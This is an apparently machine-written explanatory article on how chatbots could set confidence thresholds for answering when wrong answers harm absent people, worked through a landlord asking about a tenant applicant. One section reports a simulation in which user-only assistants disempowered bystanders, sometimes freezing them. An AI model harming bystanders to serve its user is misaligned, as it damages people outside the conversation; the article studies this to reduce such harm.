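# Setting abstention thresholds when the cost of an error falls on someone other than the user

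## Answering, abstaining and who pays for mistakes

An abstention threshold is the lowest probability of being correct at which an automated system answers a question. Below it, the system abstains, which means it declines to give the answer asked for, for example by replying "I don't know". Engineers and statisticians have studied such thresholds since the 1950s, first for machines that read printed characters and later for medical tests. Thresholds now matter for chatbots built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and sometimes produce fluent falsehoods when they lack the facts. The usual way to set a threshold is to weigh what the user gains from an answer against what the user loses from a mistake, but this doesn't account for harm to anyone else.

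Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether Edmund Tarrowby has a criminal record. Tarrowby (an invented name) has applied to rent a flat. He is not a public figure, few web pages mention him, and he takes no part in the conversation.

If the chatbot answers correctly, the landlord benefits because he can choose a tenant based on true information. Tarrowby may lose the flat if the chatbot correctly reports a conviction, but that loss is a matter of privacy rather than error. If the chatbot wrongly reports a record, the landlord turns away a good tenant, and Tarrowby loses a home and perhaps his good name. If it wrongly reports a clean record, the landlord bears most of the risk and Tarrowby, if anything, benefits. If it abstains, the landlord loses some time and may have to pay for a proper background check. Tarrowby loses almost nothing, unless the landlord takes the abstention as a hint that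 he has a record.

### Chow's rule

Statisticians call the freedom to abstain the "reject option". Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, give the example of medical screening, where a cheap test settles the clear cases and doctors send the ambiguous ones for more expensive studies. Geneticists call a rejection a "no-call".

The classical rule for using this option comes from C. K. Chow, whose paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system. The rule starts from a short list of losses. A correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1, and an abstention costs some amount d in between. Suppose the best available answer has probability p of being correct. Giving it brings an expected loss of 1 − p, while abstaining brings a certain loss of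 d. Answering is therefore the better choice when 1 − p is no larger than d, that is, when

p ≥ 1 − d.

At p = 1 − d, answering and abstaining are equally bad on average, so either will do. If the landlord thinks an abstention is one fifth as bad as an error, then d = 0.2 and the chatbot should answer when p is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure to point out that once p exceeds 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The system only has to determine whether p is above or below the threshold.

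For a yes-or-no question, d, the penalty for abstaining, must be below one half. As Yuan and Wegkamp explain, guessing by coin toss incurs an average penalty of one half, so there would be no reason to accept a larger penalty for abstaining. For questions with many possible answers, such as a date of birth, d can be larger because a blind guess is nearly always wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the rule in a form familiar from examinations. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses L points. The expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is at least zero when

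p ≥ L/(1 + L).

A penalty of L = 1 gives a threshold of 50%, L = 3 gives 75%, and L = 9 gives 90%. With L = 3, one wrong answer cancels the points from three right ones. This is Chow's rule on a different scale. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 1 + L points less, so d is the ratio of the two, 1/(1 + L). For L = 3, d is 0.25.

When L is zero, the threshold is also zero, and a system should always guess. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular benchmarks for language models score answers this way, so a model that guesses when uncertain can outrank one that abstains.

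### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the performance of a system with a threshold by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose the chatbot receives 100 questions like the landlord's. It is 95% confident in 40 of its answers, of which 38 are correct. It is 80% confident in another 30, of which 24 are correct, and 50% confident in the last 30, of which 15 are correct. Three possible thresholds give the following results.

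| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Total score if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% | 32 |
| 75% | 70 | 8 | 70% | 11.4% | 38 |
| None | 100 | 23 | 100% | 23% | 8 |

A threshold of 75% is the minimum confidence the system needs to give an answer. Most answers are well above that minimum, so the threshold does not mean that a quarter of them are wrong.

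The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on abstention in scientific reasoning, draws it by raising the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps and recording both quantities at each one. The area under the curve summarizes the result, with a smaller area meaning fewer errors across the range of coverage. In the example, risk is 5% at 40% coverage, 11.4% at 70% and 23% at 100%.

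The curve shows the available trade-offs, and the best choice among them depends on the costs. With L = 3, the 75% threshold gives the best total in the table, as the formula predicts. An operator who cannot put a number on the costs may prefer to set a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the optimal strategy for all three aims is to answer when the expected loss on a question is below some cut-off and abstain when it is above, though the method of finding the cut-off depends on the aim.

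Chow's rule also assumes calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Dawid's illustration of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 80% of the days for which the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. The chatbot in the example is calibrated because 24 of the 30 answers in which it has 80% confidence are correct, and accuracy also matches confidence in the other two groups.

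If it instead reported 99%, 90% and 80% for the same three groups, the risk-coverage curve would stay the same, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. But every answer would now exceed the 75% threshold, and the total score would drop from 38 to 8. A threshold derived from costs therefore needs calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking of answers.

Calibration alone is still a weak guarantee. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a system can be calibrated by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Overall accuracy in the example is 77%. A chatbot that reported 77% every time would be perfectly calibrated on the 100 questions, but at a 75% threshold it would again release all its answers, including the coin tosses.

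Matta and colleagues also stress that calibration holds only for the set of questions tested. Suppose that 18 of the 30 answers at 80% confidence concern well-known people and are all correct, while the other 12 concern people like Tarrowby and only 6 are correct. Overall, 80% of the answers are correct, as stated, but only 50% of those about obscure people are. The operator couldn't tell this from the overall calibration result.

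### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Researchers get a confidence score from a language model in several ways. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) includes the simplest score based on these probabilities, which is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Researchers can also ask the model for a number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a prompt that requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The P(True) method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The model first proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true, and the score is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". With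 0.6 on "True" and 0.2 on "False", the score is 0.75. Researchers can also ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure what share of the answers agree. If 12 of 16 replies give Tarrowby a clean record, that answer also scores 0.75.

None of these numbers is automatically the p in Chow's rule. A token probability measures how likely a piece of wording is in its context. Kim and Kang computed token probabilities for the same answers, changing only the text before them. Across five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the average score rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The shift also appeared in larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. A cut-off chosen for one prompt would not work for the other.

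Matta and colleagues compared stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among 16 replies on 1,500 short factual questions, using an open model with 30 billion parameters. The first two scores were close to certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. Their calibration errors were 0.70 or higher, against 0.25 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Agreement did best, but a typical gap of 25 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large for a rule that has to distinguish 70% from 80%. In a separate test, paraphrasing a question changed the agreement score by 0.16 on average.

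### Doubt and the refusal of harmful requests

Chatbots also decline for reasons that have little to do with confidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes three grounds for declining. The question may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack confidence in its answer, or the request or answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. All three could apply to the landlord's question. Two men may be called Edmund Tarrowby, the model may have no reliable information on either, and the operator may forbid the chatbot to discuss private people's convictions.

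Asking whether certainty would change the response distinguishes doubt from the refusal of a harmful request. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent should refuse even more firmly if its recipe is right, because the harm comes from the correct answer. A chatbot that declines the landlord's question out of doubt could answer it after finding a reliable court record, if privacy rules permit. A confidence threshold is a tool for handling doubt, so raising it does not address the danger of a correct nerve agent recipe.

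A false accusation against Tarrowby is hard to classify in this scheme because the harm to him is a matter of values but occurs only if the answer is wrong. The size of that harm should therefore affect how much confidence is enough to answer. Wen and colleagues score answerability, confidence and human values separately and let the system's designer choose how to combine them, for example with weighted averages, logical operations or custom thresholds. They do not derive the threshold from the size of the harm.

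### One cost, and no name attached to it

Chow's framework can cover a serious injury because it allows the cost of an error to be any number. It can also assign different costs to different errors. Yuan and Wegkamp work out a version in which one type of mistake costs more than the other, with risk management and medical diagnosis in mind. For the landlord's question, suppose that falsely reporting a record costs 1, falsely reporting a clean record costs 0.25, and abstaining costs 0.1. The chatbot should then report a record only when it is at least 90% sure, but it may report a clean one when it is at least 60% sure.

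All these costs come from outside the theory. Chow's earlier paper, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), minimised expected loss under a weight function "preassigned to measure the consequences of system decisions". The mathematics does not specify who assigns the function or whose consequences it measures. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of a rejection is hard to set when its units differ from those of the cost of an error, as with an hour of the landlord's time and a stranger's reputation. Kalai and colleagues call the true usefulness of a response "context specific and subjective" and concede that assessing different harms is difficult.

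The omission matters little in the settings where the theory was developed. A patient in a screening programme bears both the consequences of a wrong diagnosis and the burden of further tests, so d describes a trade-off between harms to the same person. In the landlord's case, he bears the burden of an abstention, but the worst error would mainly harm Tarrowby. Considering only his own losses, the landlord might set L at 1 and accept any answer that is at least 50% likely to be correct. Tarrowby gains little or nothing from a correct answer and could lose his home over a wrong one, so he would want L to be far higher, say 19, which puts the threshold at 95%. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct would meet the landlord's threshold but not Tarrowby's, and Chow's rule works equally well with either value of L.

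## The threshold once harm to an absent person is counted

Chow's rule uses a single number for the loss from an error, but an operator can include both the landlord's loss and Tarrowby's in that number. Let b be the landlord's benefit from a correct answer, u his loss from a wrong one, and a his loss if the chatbot abstains. Let h be the average harm that a wrong answer does to Tarrowby, and let w be the fraction of h that the rule counts, from 0 to 1. Economists call a harm like h an externality, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as "uncompensated costs imposed on third parties".

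### Deriving the rule

Suppose the chatbot's best answer has probability p of being correct. If it gives that answer, the landlord gains b with probability p. With probability 1 − p he loses u and Tarrowby loses h, of which the rule counts w·h. The expected value of answering is therefore

p·b − (1 − p)(u + w·h).

Abstaining costs the landlord a whatever the truth is, so its value is −a. Answering is at least as good when

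p·b − (1 − p)(u + w·h) ≥ −a.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p(b + u + w·h) ≥ u + w·h − a,

and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

p ≥ (u + w·h − a)/(b + u + w·h).

Setting w = 0 leaves out Tarrowby's harm and gives the user-only threshold, (u − a)/(b + u). Setting w = 1 counts that harm in full and gives the full-cost threshold, (u + h − a)/(b + u + h).

Two known formulas are special cases of this rule. With b = 1, a = 0 and w = 0, it becomes Kalai and colleagues' L/(1 + L), with u in place of L. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold of (L − C)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer and C is the penalty for refusing an answerable question. This is the rule with b = 1, a = C and a single undivided penalty for error.

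Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting b + a for B and u + w·h − a for H gives the threshold above. The paper also adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment. A patient who counts bleeding double, for instance, should need twice the probability of disease before accepting a blood thinner. This weight resembles w, but patients apply it to their own harm, whereas w discounts harm to someone else.

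### The landlord's question in numbers

For illustration, let b = 1, u = 1, a = 0.5 and h = 20. The landlord loses as much from a wrong answer as he gains from a correct one, and an abstention is half as bad for him as a wrong answer. Losing a home and a good name is 20 times as bad for Tarrowby as a wrong answer is for the landlord.

The threshold is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 when only effects on the user are counted, and (1 + 20 − 0.5)/22, or about 0.93, when harm to the absent person is counted too. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least one half, so a chatbot with a threshold of 0.25 would never abstain.

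If the chatbot is 80% sure that Tarrowby has a record, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 to the landlord, while abstaining is worth −0.5. When the harm to Tarrowby is also counted, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 21 = −3.4. Over 100 such questions, the 100 landlords together gain 60 points and the 20 people falsely accused lose 400. If the chatbot abstained every time, the landlords would lose 50 points and the people they asked about would lose nothing.

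Even a small weight changes the threshold considerably. If the rule counts only a tenth of Tarrowby's harm, the threshold is (1 + 2 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625, more than halfway from 0.25 (no weight) to 0.93 (full weight). At w = 0.5 it is 0.875. An operator undecided between half and full weight is therefore choosing between fairly similar thresholds, at least when h is this large.

All the costs must be measured from the same baseline. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends the situation just before the decision, and uses a German credit dataset to show how people mix baselines. The dataset's published costs were 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for turning away a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But turning a customer away leaves the bank with the same money whether or not that customer would have repaid, so both rejections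 must have the same cost. The 1 is a missed profit, which should instead be counted as a gain on loans that customers repay.

The equivalent mistake here would be to include the landlord's missed benefit in a, which would raise a from 0.5 to 1.5 and lower the full-cost threshold from 0.93 to 0.89. The user-only threshold would fall below zero, so even a guess with no chance of being right would seem better than abstaining. Since b already includes the benefit of a correct answer, a should include only what leaves the landlord worse off than before he asked, such as wasted time.

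### Between the two thresholds

When p is between 0.25 and 0.93, the landlord is better off with an answer, but he and Tarrowby together are better off with an abstention. At p = 0.8, an answer improves the landlord's position by 1.1 points and worsens Tarrowby's by an average of 4. An operator who adjusts the chatbot according to landlords' ratings would see the landlord's gain but not Tarrowby's loss.

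Telling the landlord the probability doesn't solve this. If the chatbot gives an 80% probability that Tarrowby has a record, the landlord still has to decide whether to act on it, and his threshold, based on his own losses, is 0.25.

Antibiotics create a similar conflict, because each prescription helps bacteria become resistant and so makes the drug less useful to other patients. *Discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse* (Diamant, Baruch and colleagues, 2021) models two doctors who must decide whether to prescribe before the laboratory results arrive. Each doctor sets the minimum probability of bacterial infection for prescribing, aiming to do the best for his own present and future patients. The paper proves that the doctors always prescribe more than would be best for all patients together. They do so even though they have some reason for restraint, since resistance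 will also harm their own future patients, whereas the landlord may never deal with Tarrowby again.

The proposed remedy is to give doctors less information. A doctor who knows that a patient's temperature is 38.9 °C will be tempted to treat even if the recommended cut-off is 39 °C. A doctor who knows only that the temperature is below 39 °C will be less tempted, because the patient could be perfectly healthy. In the model, this works if the probability of infection differs between the "high" and "low" groups by at least the overall probability of infection.

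The provider's own interests can also affect the threshold. *Influencing Primary Care Antibiotic Prescription Behavior Using Financial Incentives* presents a model in which time pressure leads doctors to prescribe at a lower probability of infection than would be best even for the patient. The payer, who takes resistance into account, prefers a higher threshold.

### Simulated assistants that serve one person

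In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study how an assistant that learns to help only its user affects a bystander. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and score a point for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. It learns by trial and error from a reward based on the user alone.

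The researchers measured each person's "empowerment", roughly how much that person's moves affect where they end up. Formally, it is the mutual information between a person's actions and their later position. Someone who ends up on the same square whatever they do has no empowerment. A bystander counted as disempowered if they had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

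Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Objective: increase the user's empowerment | Objective: help the user reach an inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
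| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could only move nearby boxes. When it could also freeze the bystander for three turns, the rates were 27% and 96% on the same layouts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The other objective already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant had less reason to stop them.

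Some of the harm came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because the user never needed to go to that corner.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which corresponds to w = 1. They compared it with the user-only assistant on 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, while the user's reward fell significantly. The landlord would face a similar loss if the chatbot moved from the user-only to the full-cost threshold, since he would no longer get answers with confidence between the two thresholds.

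A controlled comparison in a gridworld can show that a bystander may lose out without any malice or malfunction, and that the choice of objective affects how often this happens. It provides little evidence of how often real assistants harm people. The program that generated the layouts starts the user in a cramped spot with boxes nearby, and on 25 squares people easily get in each other's way. The definition of disempowerment counts any loss, however small, and the bystander never learns to avoid the assistant. These assistants also make no factual claims, so the percentages cannot give a value for h.

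### Changing the assumptions

The full-cost threshold is 0.93 if wrong answers do 20 points of harm on average. But suppose the landlord asks what is known about Tarrowby in general, and only one wrong answer in ten alleges a crime. The others get his age or employer wrong and do no harm. The average harm is then 2 points, and the full-cost threshold is 0.625. Setting w = 0.1 gives the same threshold, but here the rule counts the harm in full and the harm is rarer.

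A single threshold based on the average would give the wrong result for both kinds of claim. A 70% chance that Tarrowby is a burglar would pass, even though stating it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 21 = −5.6. A 50% chance that he works for the post office would fail, although the landlord would rather have that guess than nothing. It is better to sort the claims first and apply 0.93 to the allegation and 0.25 to the job. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards. In his example, approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. The bank should therefore approve a $100 purchase if it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 purchase only if it is at least 96% likely to be.

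Harm can also grow with the size of the audience. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that Google's AI summary falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender, and that a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled his concert after seeing it. MacIsaac later sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). Anyone who looks up a name may see a search summary, while only the landlord sees the chatbot's reply. If h rises from 20 to 200 and nothing else changes, the full-cost threshold rises from 93.2% to 99.3%.

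A larger audience usually increases the total stakes for readers as well as the harm to Tarrowby. If 100 landlords with the same stakes read the same answer, and each reading does Tarrowby another 20 points of harm, then b, u, a and h are all 100 times as large and the threshold stays at 0.93. A larger audience raises the threshold only if harm grows faster than usefulness, for example because most readers don't need the information. Because Tarrowby can lose the same flat only once, the harm may also level off as the audience grows, which can lower the threshold.

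One error may hurt several people. If Tarrowby's partner and two children lose their home with him, and each suffers as much as he does, h is 80 and the threshold is 0.98. An answer that names several people can also be wrong about each one separately. Suppose the chatbot lists three applicants with convictions and is 95% sure about each. If the errors are independent, the whole list has only an 86% chance of being correct, which is below the 0.93 threshold, although each name alone is above it. If the landlord can use each name separately, the chatbot should apply the threshold to each one.

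So far the calculation has included no harm to absent people from an abstention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the effects of an AI agent's actions on outsiders as a cost, but concedes that some actions benefit outsiders and that a complete account would subtract those benefits. Suppose a detective asks a system to identify the man who attacked a woman. The woman is also absent, and she may suffer further harm, k, if the attacker remains free. Adding k to the cost of an abstention reduces the full-cost threshold to (u + h − a − k)/(b + u + h). With k = 10 and the other values as before, the threshold is 0.48.

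But naming the wrong man also leaves the attacker free, so k counts toward the harm of a wrong answer too. This makes the threshold (u + h − a)/(b + u + h + k), or 0.64. The danger to the woman is still a reason to accept more risk of error than 0.93 allows, but it does not justify naming a suspect who is as likely to be innocent as guilty. The value of k should cover only the harm that abstaining causes, which may be small if the detective has other good leads.

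A correct answer can do harm too. Let c be the harm to Tarrowby when the chatbot correctly reports an old conviction. If c is counted in full, the value of a correct answer falls from b to b − c. With c = 1 the threshold rises to 0.98. With c = 2 it would be 1.03, which no probability can reach, so the chatbot should never answer. Whether c should count at all is a privacy question that no accuracy threshold can settle, because it depends on whether the landlord has a right to know about the conviction.

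### Partial answers

A chatbot can do more than give a full answer or abstain. It can say something less specific, direct the landlord to a source, or ask which Edmund Tarrowby he means. Let F be the value of the best of these fallbacks. A full answer now has to be worth at least F, so F replaces −a in the derivation and the threshold becomes

(u + w·h + F)/(b + u + w·h).

The better the fallback, the higher the threshold for a full answer. The table assumes that the fallback does Tarrowby no harm.

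| Fallback | F | User-only threshold | Full-cost threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Directions to the court records | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| A useful partial answer | +0.3 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

The user-only threshold rises much faster, so the gap between the two thresholds shrinks from 0.68 to 0.32. A good fallback makes the landlord less willing to accept a doubtful answer, which reduces his conflict with Tarrowby without anyone having to agree on w.

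*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a system that makes long answers less specific where the model's confidence is low. The model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and states its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, it writes several less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that passes the threshold. It might, for example, reduce an uncertain date of birth to the year.

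They tested five models on 183 biography requests and 76 questions on other subjects, and compared this method with deleting doubtful claims. They measured coverage as the share of information kept. "Born in London" counted for 0.39 and "born in England" for 0.28, because fewer people were born in London. On the biographies, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 21% smaller on average than with deletion, and 36% smaller for GPT-5.2. However, the subjects were notable people, and an automated checker compared the claims with Wikipedia, where Tarrowby does not appear.

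The measure of risk also counts all errors equally, which matters for accusations. "Tarrowby has a criminal record" is vaguer than "Tarrowby was convicted of burglary in 2014" and more likely to be true, but if it is false, the landlord will probably still turn him away. Making a claim vaguer raises p without necessarily reducing h. A better partial answer would leave out the allegation and direct the landlord to a reliable check.

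Citing a source can reduce h, the harm to the absent person, if the landlord reads it before he acts. If he catches three out of four errors, h falls from 20 to 5 and the threshold that counts this harm falls to 0.79, so the answer at p = 0.8 would just pass. The reduction depends on how carefully the landlord checks the source and on whether the source is about the right person. The false claims about MacIsaac came from articles about another man with the same last name.

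When the doubt is about identity, the chatbot can ask for a date of birth or an address. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, gives a rule for when to ask. The assistant should ask if the question would lower the chance of error by more than the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from an error. In the landlord's case, an error leaves the landlord and Tarrowby together 22 points worse off than a correct answer. Suppose the question leaves the landlord 0.2 points worse off and reduces the chance of error to 2%. The chatbot should ask whenever its initial chance of error is above 0.2/22 + 0.02, or about 3%. If only the effects on the landlord count, the threshold is 12%.

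Models often fail to ask even when information is obviously missing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one that didn't identify the person or thing it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said whom the model assumed the question was about. The researchers used the lowest available reasoning settings and asked for concise answers, so models with more time to think might ask more often. But a shared name is harder to notice than a missing one, because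 the landlord's question looks complete.

The rule for when to ask a clarifying question also matters. One prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells the model to ask only if it can reliably give different answers for at least two readings of the question, and to answer directly if it has a reliable answer for only one. This usually saves the user a pointless question. But if the chatbot has good information about a convicted Edmund Tarrowby in another city and none about the man who wants the flat, this prompt would lead it to give the landlord the other man's record without asking which Tarrowby he meant.

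## Arguments over how much weight the absent person's harm should get

The threshold formula does not specify w, but a provider applies some value of w even if it never discusses the choice. If its chatbot answers the landlord whenever it is at least 80% sure, the provider counts a little over a quarter of Tarrowby's harm, because w = 0.275 gives a threshold of 0.8. The economics of accident law offers a reason to count the harm in full. Writers on criminal proof and on the ethics of belief give reasons to protect Tarrowby further, and free-speech lawyers give reasons to protect him less.

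### Equal weight: making the provider pay

The moral case for w = 1 is that losing a home is as bad for Tarrowby as it would be for the landlord, and his absence from the conversation doesn't make it any less bad. The practical difficulty is that the provider doesn't suffer the loss. Economists usually propose making the provider pay for it.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared two ways of doing so. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than due care. Shavell judged each rule by the activity's total benefit minus accident losses and the cost of prevention. In one of his cases, sellers injure strangers (people who are neither their customers nor their employees), such as when taxi drivers hit pedestrians. A provider that sells the landlord a false report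 about Tarrowby also fits this case.

Suppose strict liability makes the provider pay Tarrowby 20 points whenever a false report makes him lose the flat. At 80% confidence, the provider's expected payment is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. An answer is worth only 1.1 points more to the landlord than an abstention, so the landlord would not pay enough to cover this, and the provider does better to abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected payment is 1 point and the answer is worth 1.4 points more than an abstention, so the provider can sell it. The two amounts are equal at 93% confidence, so pursuing its own profit leads the provider to the full-cost threshold.

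Negligence requires a court to decide what due care is. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P·L.

Here the precaution is to abstain, and its burden is what the landlord gives up. Answering is negligent at 80% confidence, where the burden (1.1) is less than the expected harm to the absent person (4), but not at 95%, where the burden (1.4) is more than the expected harm (1). The confidence threshold for answering is again 0.93.

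The two rules differ once the chatbot's confidence is above that threshold. At 95%, one answer in twenty is still wrong. Strict liability compensates the people those answers harm, while negligence leaves them with the loss. Shavell showed that the choice of rule also affects how much of the activity people do. If taxi drivers who take due care owe nothing, fares don't cover pedestrians' injuries, and people take too many taxis. Suppose an idle neighbour would get 0.2 points of satisfaction from knowing whether Tarrowby has a record. At 95% confidence, the answer does Tarrowby 1 point of harm on average. Under strict liability, the price would include compensation for that harm, and the neighbour wouldn't ask. Under negligence he might well ask, unless the court set a separate standard of care for idle questions.

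Courts can't easily decide how many taxi rides people should take, so Shavell concluded that the best standard of due care is usually stricter than it would be if they could. For the chatbot, that means a threshold somewhat above 0.93. He also warned that firms will neglect anything the standard leaves out, such as research into safety. A provider could meet a court's threshold and still spend too little on making its confidence scores accurate.

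Existing law applies strict liability to a few activities, including keeping wild animals. Shavell describes these as unusual activities that endanger people going about their ordinary lives. Applying for a flat is part of ordinary life. But Shavell admits that his analysis doesn't explain why negligence is the dominant rule in Anglo-American and Western European law.

Liability would be unnecessary if the parties could bargain. Tarrowby, who knows that he has no record, would give as much as 20 points to prevent a false report, and the landlord would accept a little over 1.1 points to go without the answer. Shavell assumes that strangers don't make such bargains because an injurer would find it very difficult to make a deal with every potential victim. Tarrowby has a worse problem because he doesn't know about the question. Even if he did, offering to pay for silence would suggest that he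 had a record.

Competition won't protect the applicant either. Restaurants have a reason to prevent food poisoning even if nobody can sue them, because diners will avoid the ones they know cause it. Landlords will likewise abandon a chatbot whose mistakes cost them money, but they have no such reason to leave one whose mistakes harm only applicants. Without liability, the market therefore favours the user-only threshold of 0.25.

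All this depends on the victim being able to collect. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that liability is weaker when injurers might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. Tarrowby may hear only that the flat has gone to someone else, so he may have no reason to sue. If one in ten people in his position sues and recovers the full 20 points, the provider's expected bill falls to 2 points and its threshold to 0.625, just as if it had chosen w = 0.1. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, also compares liability with regulation and corrective taxes. A regulator or tax office could act without waiting for Tarrowby to sue, but it would have to estimate h without his evidence.

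### More than equal weight: consent and criminal proof

The landlord chose to ask and would benefit from a correct answer, while Tarrowby did not agree to the risk and gains little or nothing. The legal scholar George Fletcher, whose work Shavell discusses, argued for strict liability where one party creates a "nonreciprocal" risk for another. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other, but Tarrowby poses no comparable risk to the landlord.

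Fletcher's argument is a good reason to compensate Tarrowby, but compensating for the full harm only gives w = 1. A higher weight also requires the claim that a loss to someone who never agreed to the risk matters more than an equal gain to someone who did. With w = 2, the threshold is 0.96, so at 95% confidence the chatbot would withhold an answer worth 1.4 points to the landlord to spare Tarrowby an average of 1 point. If Tarrowby has an absolute right not to face the risk of a false accusation, no finite weight is enough, and the chatbot can report a record only when it is certain.

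Criminal courts already treat a mistake against the accused as much worse than one in his favour. John Kaplan, a law professor, derived the standard of proof from this asymmetry in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of lecture notes, restates the argument. Let P be the probability of guilt, Dg the badness of acquitting a guilty person, and Di the badness of convicting an innocent one. A court should convict when P·Dg > (1 − P)·Di, which gives

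P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di).

If the two errors are equally bad, the standard of proof is 50%, roughly the "preponderance of the evidence" that civil courts require. If a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the standard is 95%, an example Shaviro uses in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*. Opinions on the ratio vary widely. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) quotes Voltaire, who thought it better to acquit two guilty people than to condemn one innocent, and Benjamin Franklin, who said a hundred.

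The equivalent ratio for the landlord's question is (u + w·h − a)/(b + a). The numerator is how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining, and the denominator is how much better a right answer is than abstaining. The last column of the table gives the weight on Tarrowby's harm that produces each ratio.

| Badness of a false accusation relative to a missed one | Required probability | Equivalent w for the landlord's question |
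|---|---|---|
| 2 (Voltaire) | 67% | 0.13 |
| 13.7 (full-cost threshold) | 93% | 1 |
| 19 | 95% | 1.4 |
| 100 (Franklin) | 99% | 7.5 |

Counting Tarrowby's harm once, at its full value, already produces a standard close to that of a criminal trial. A high standard of proof is therefore weak evidence that courts give the accused's suffering extra weight, since they may simply think prison is a very great harm. Kaplan's ratio combines the size of the harm with the weight given to it, and verdicts alone are not enough to separate the two.

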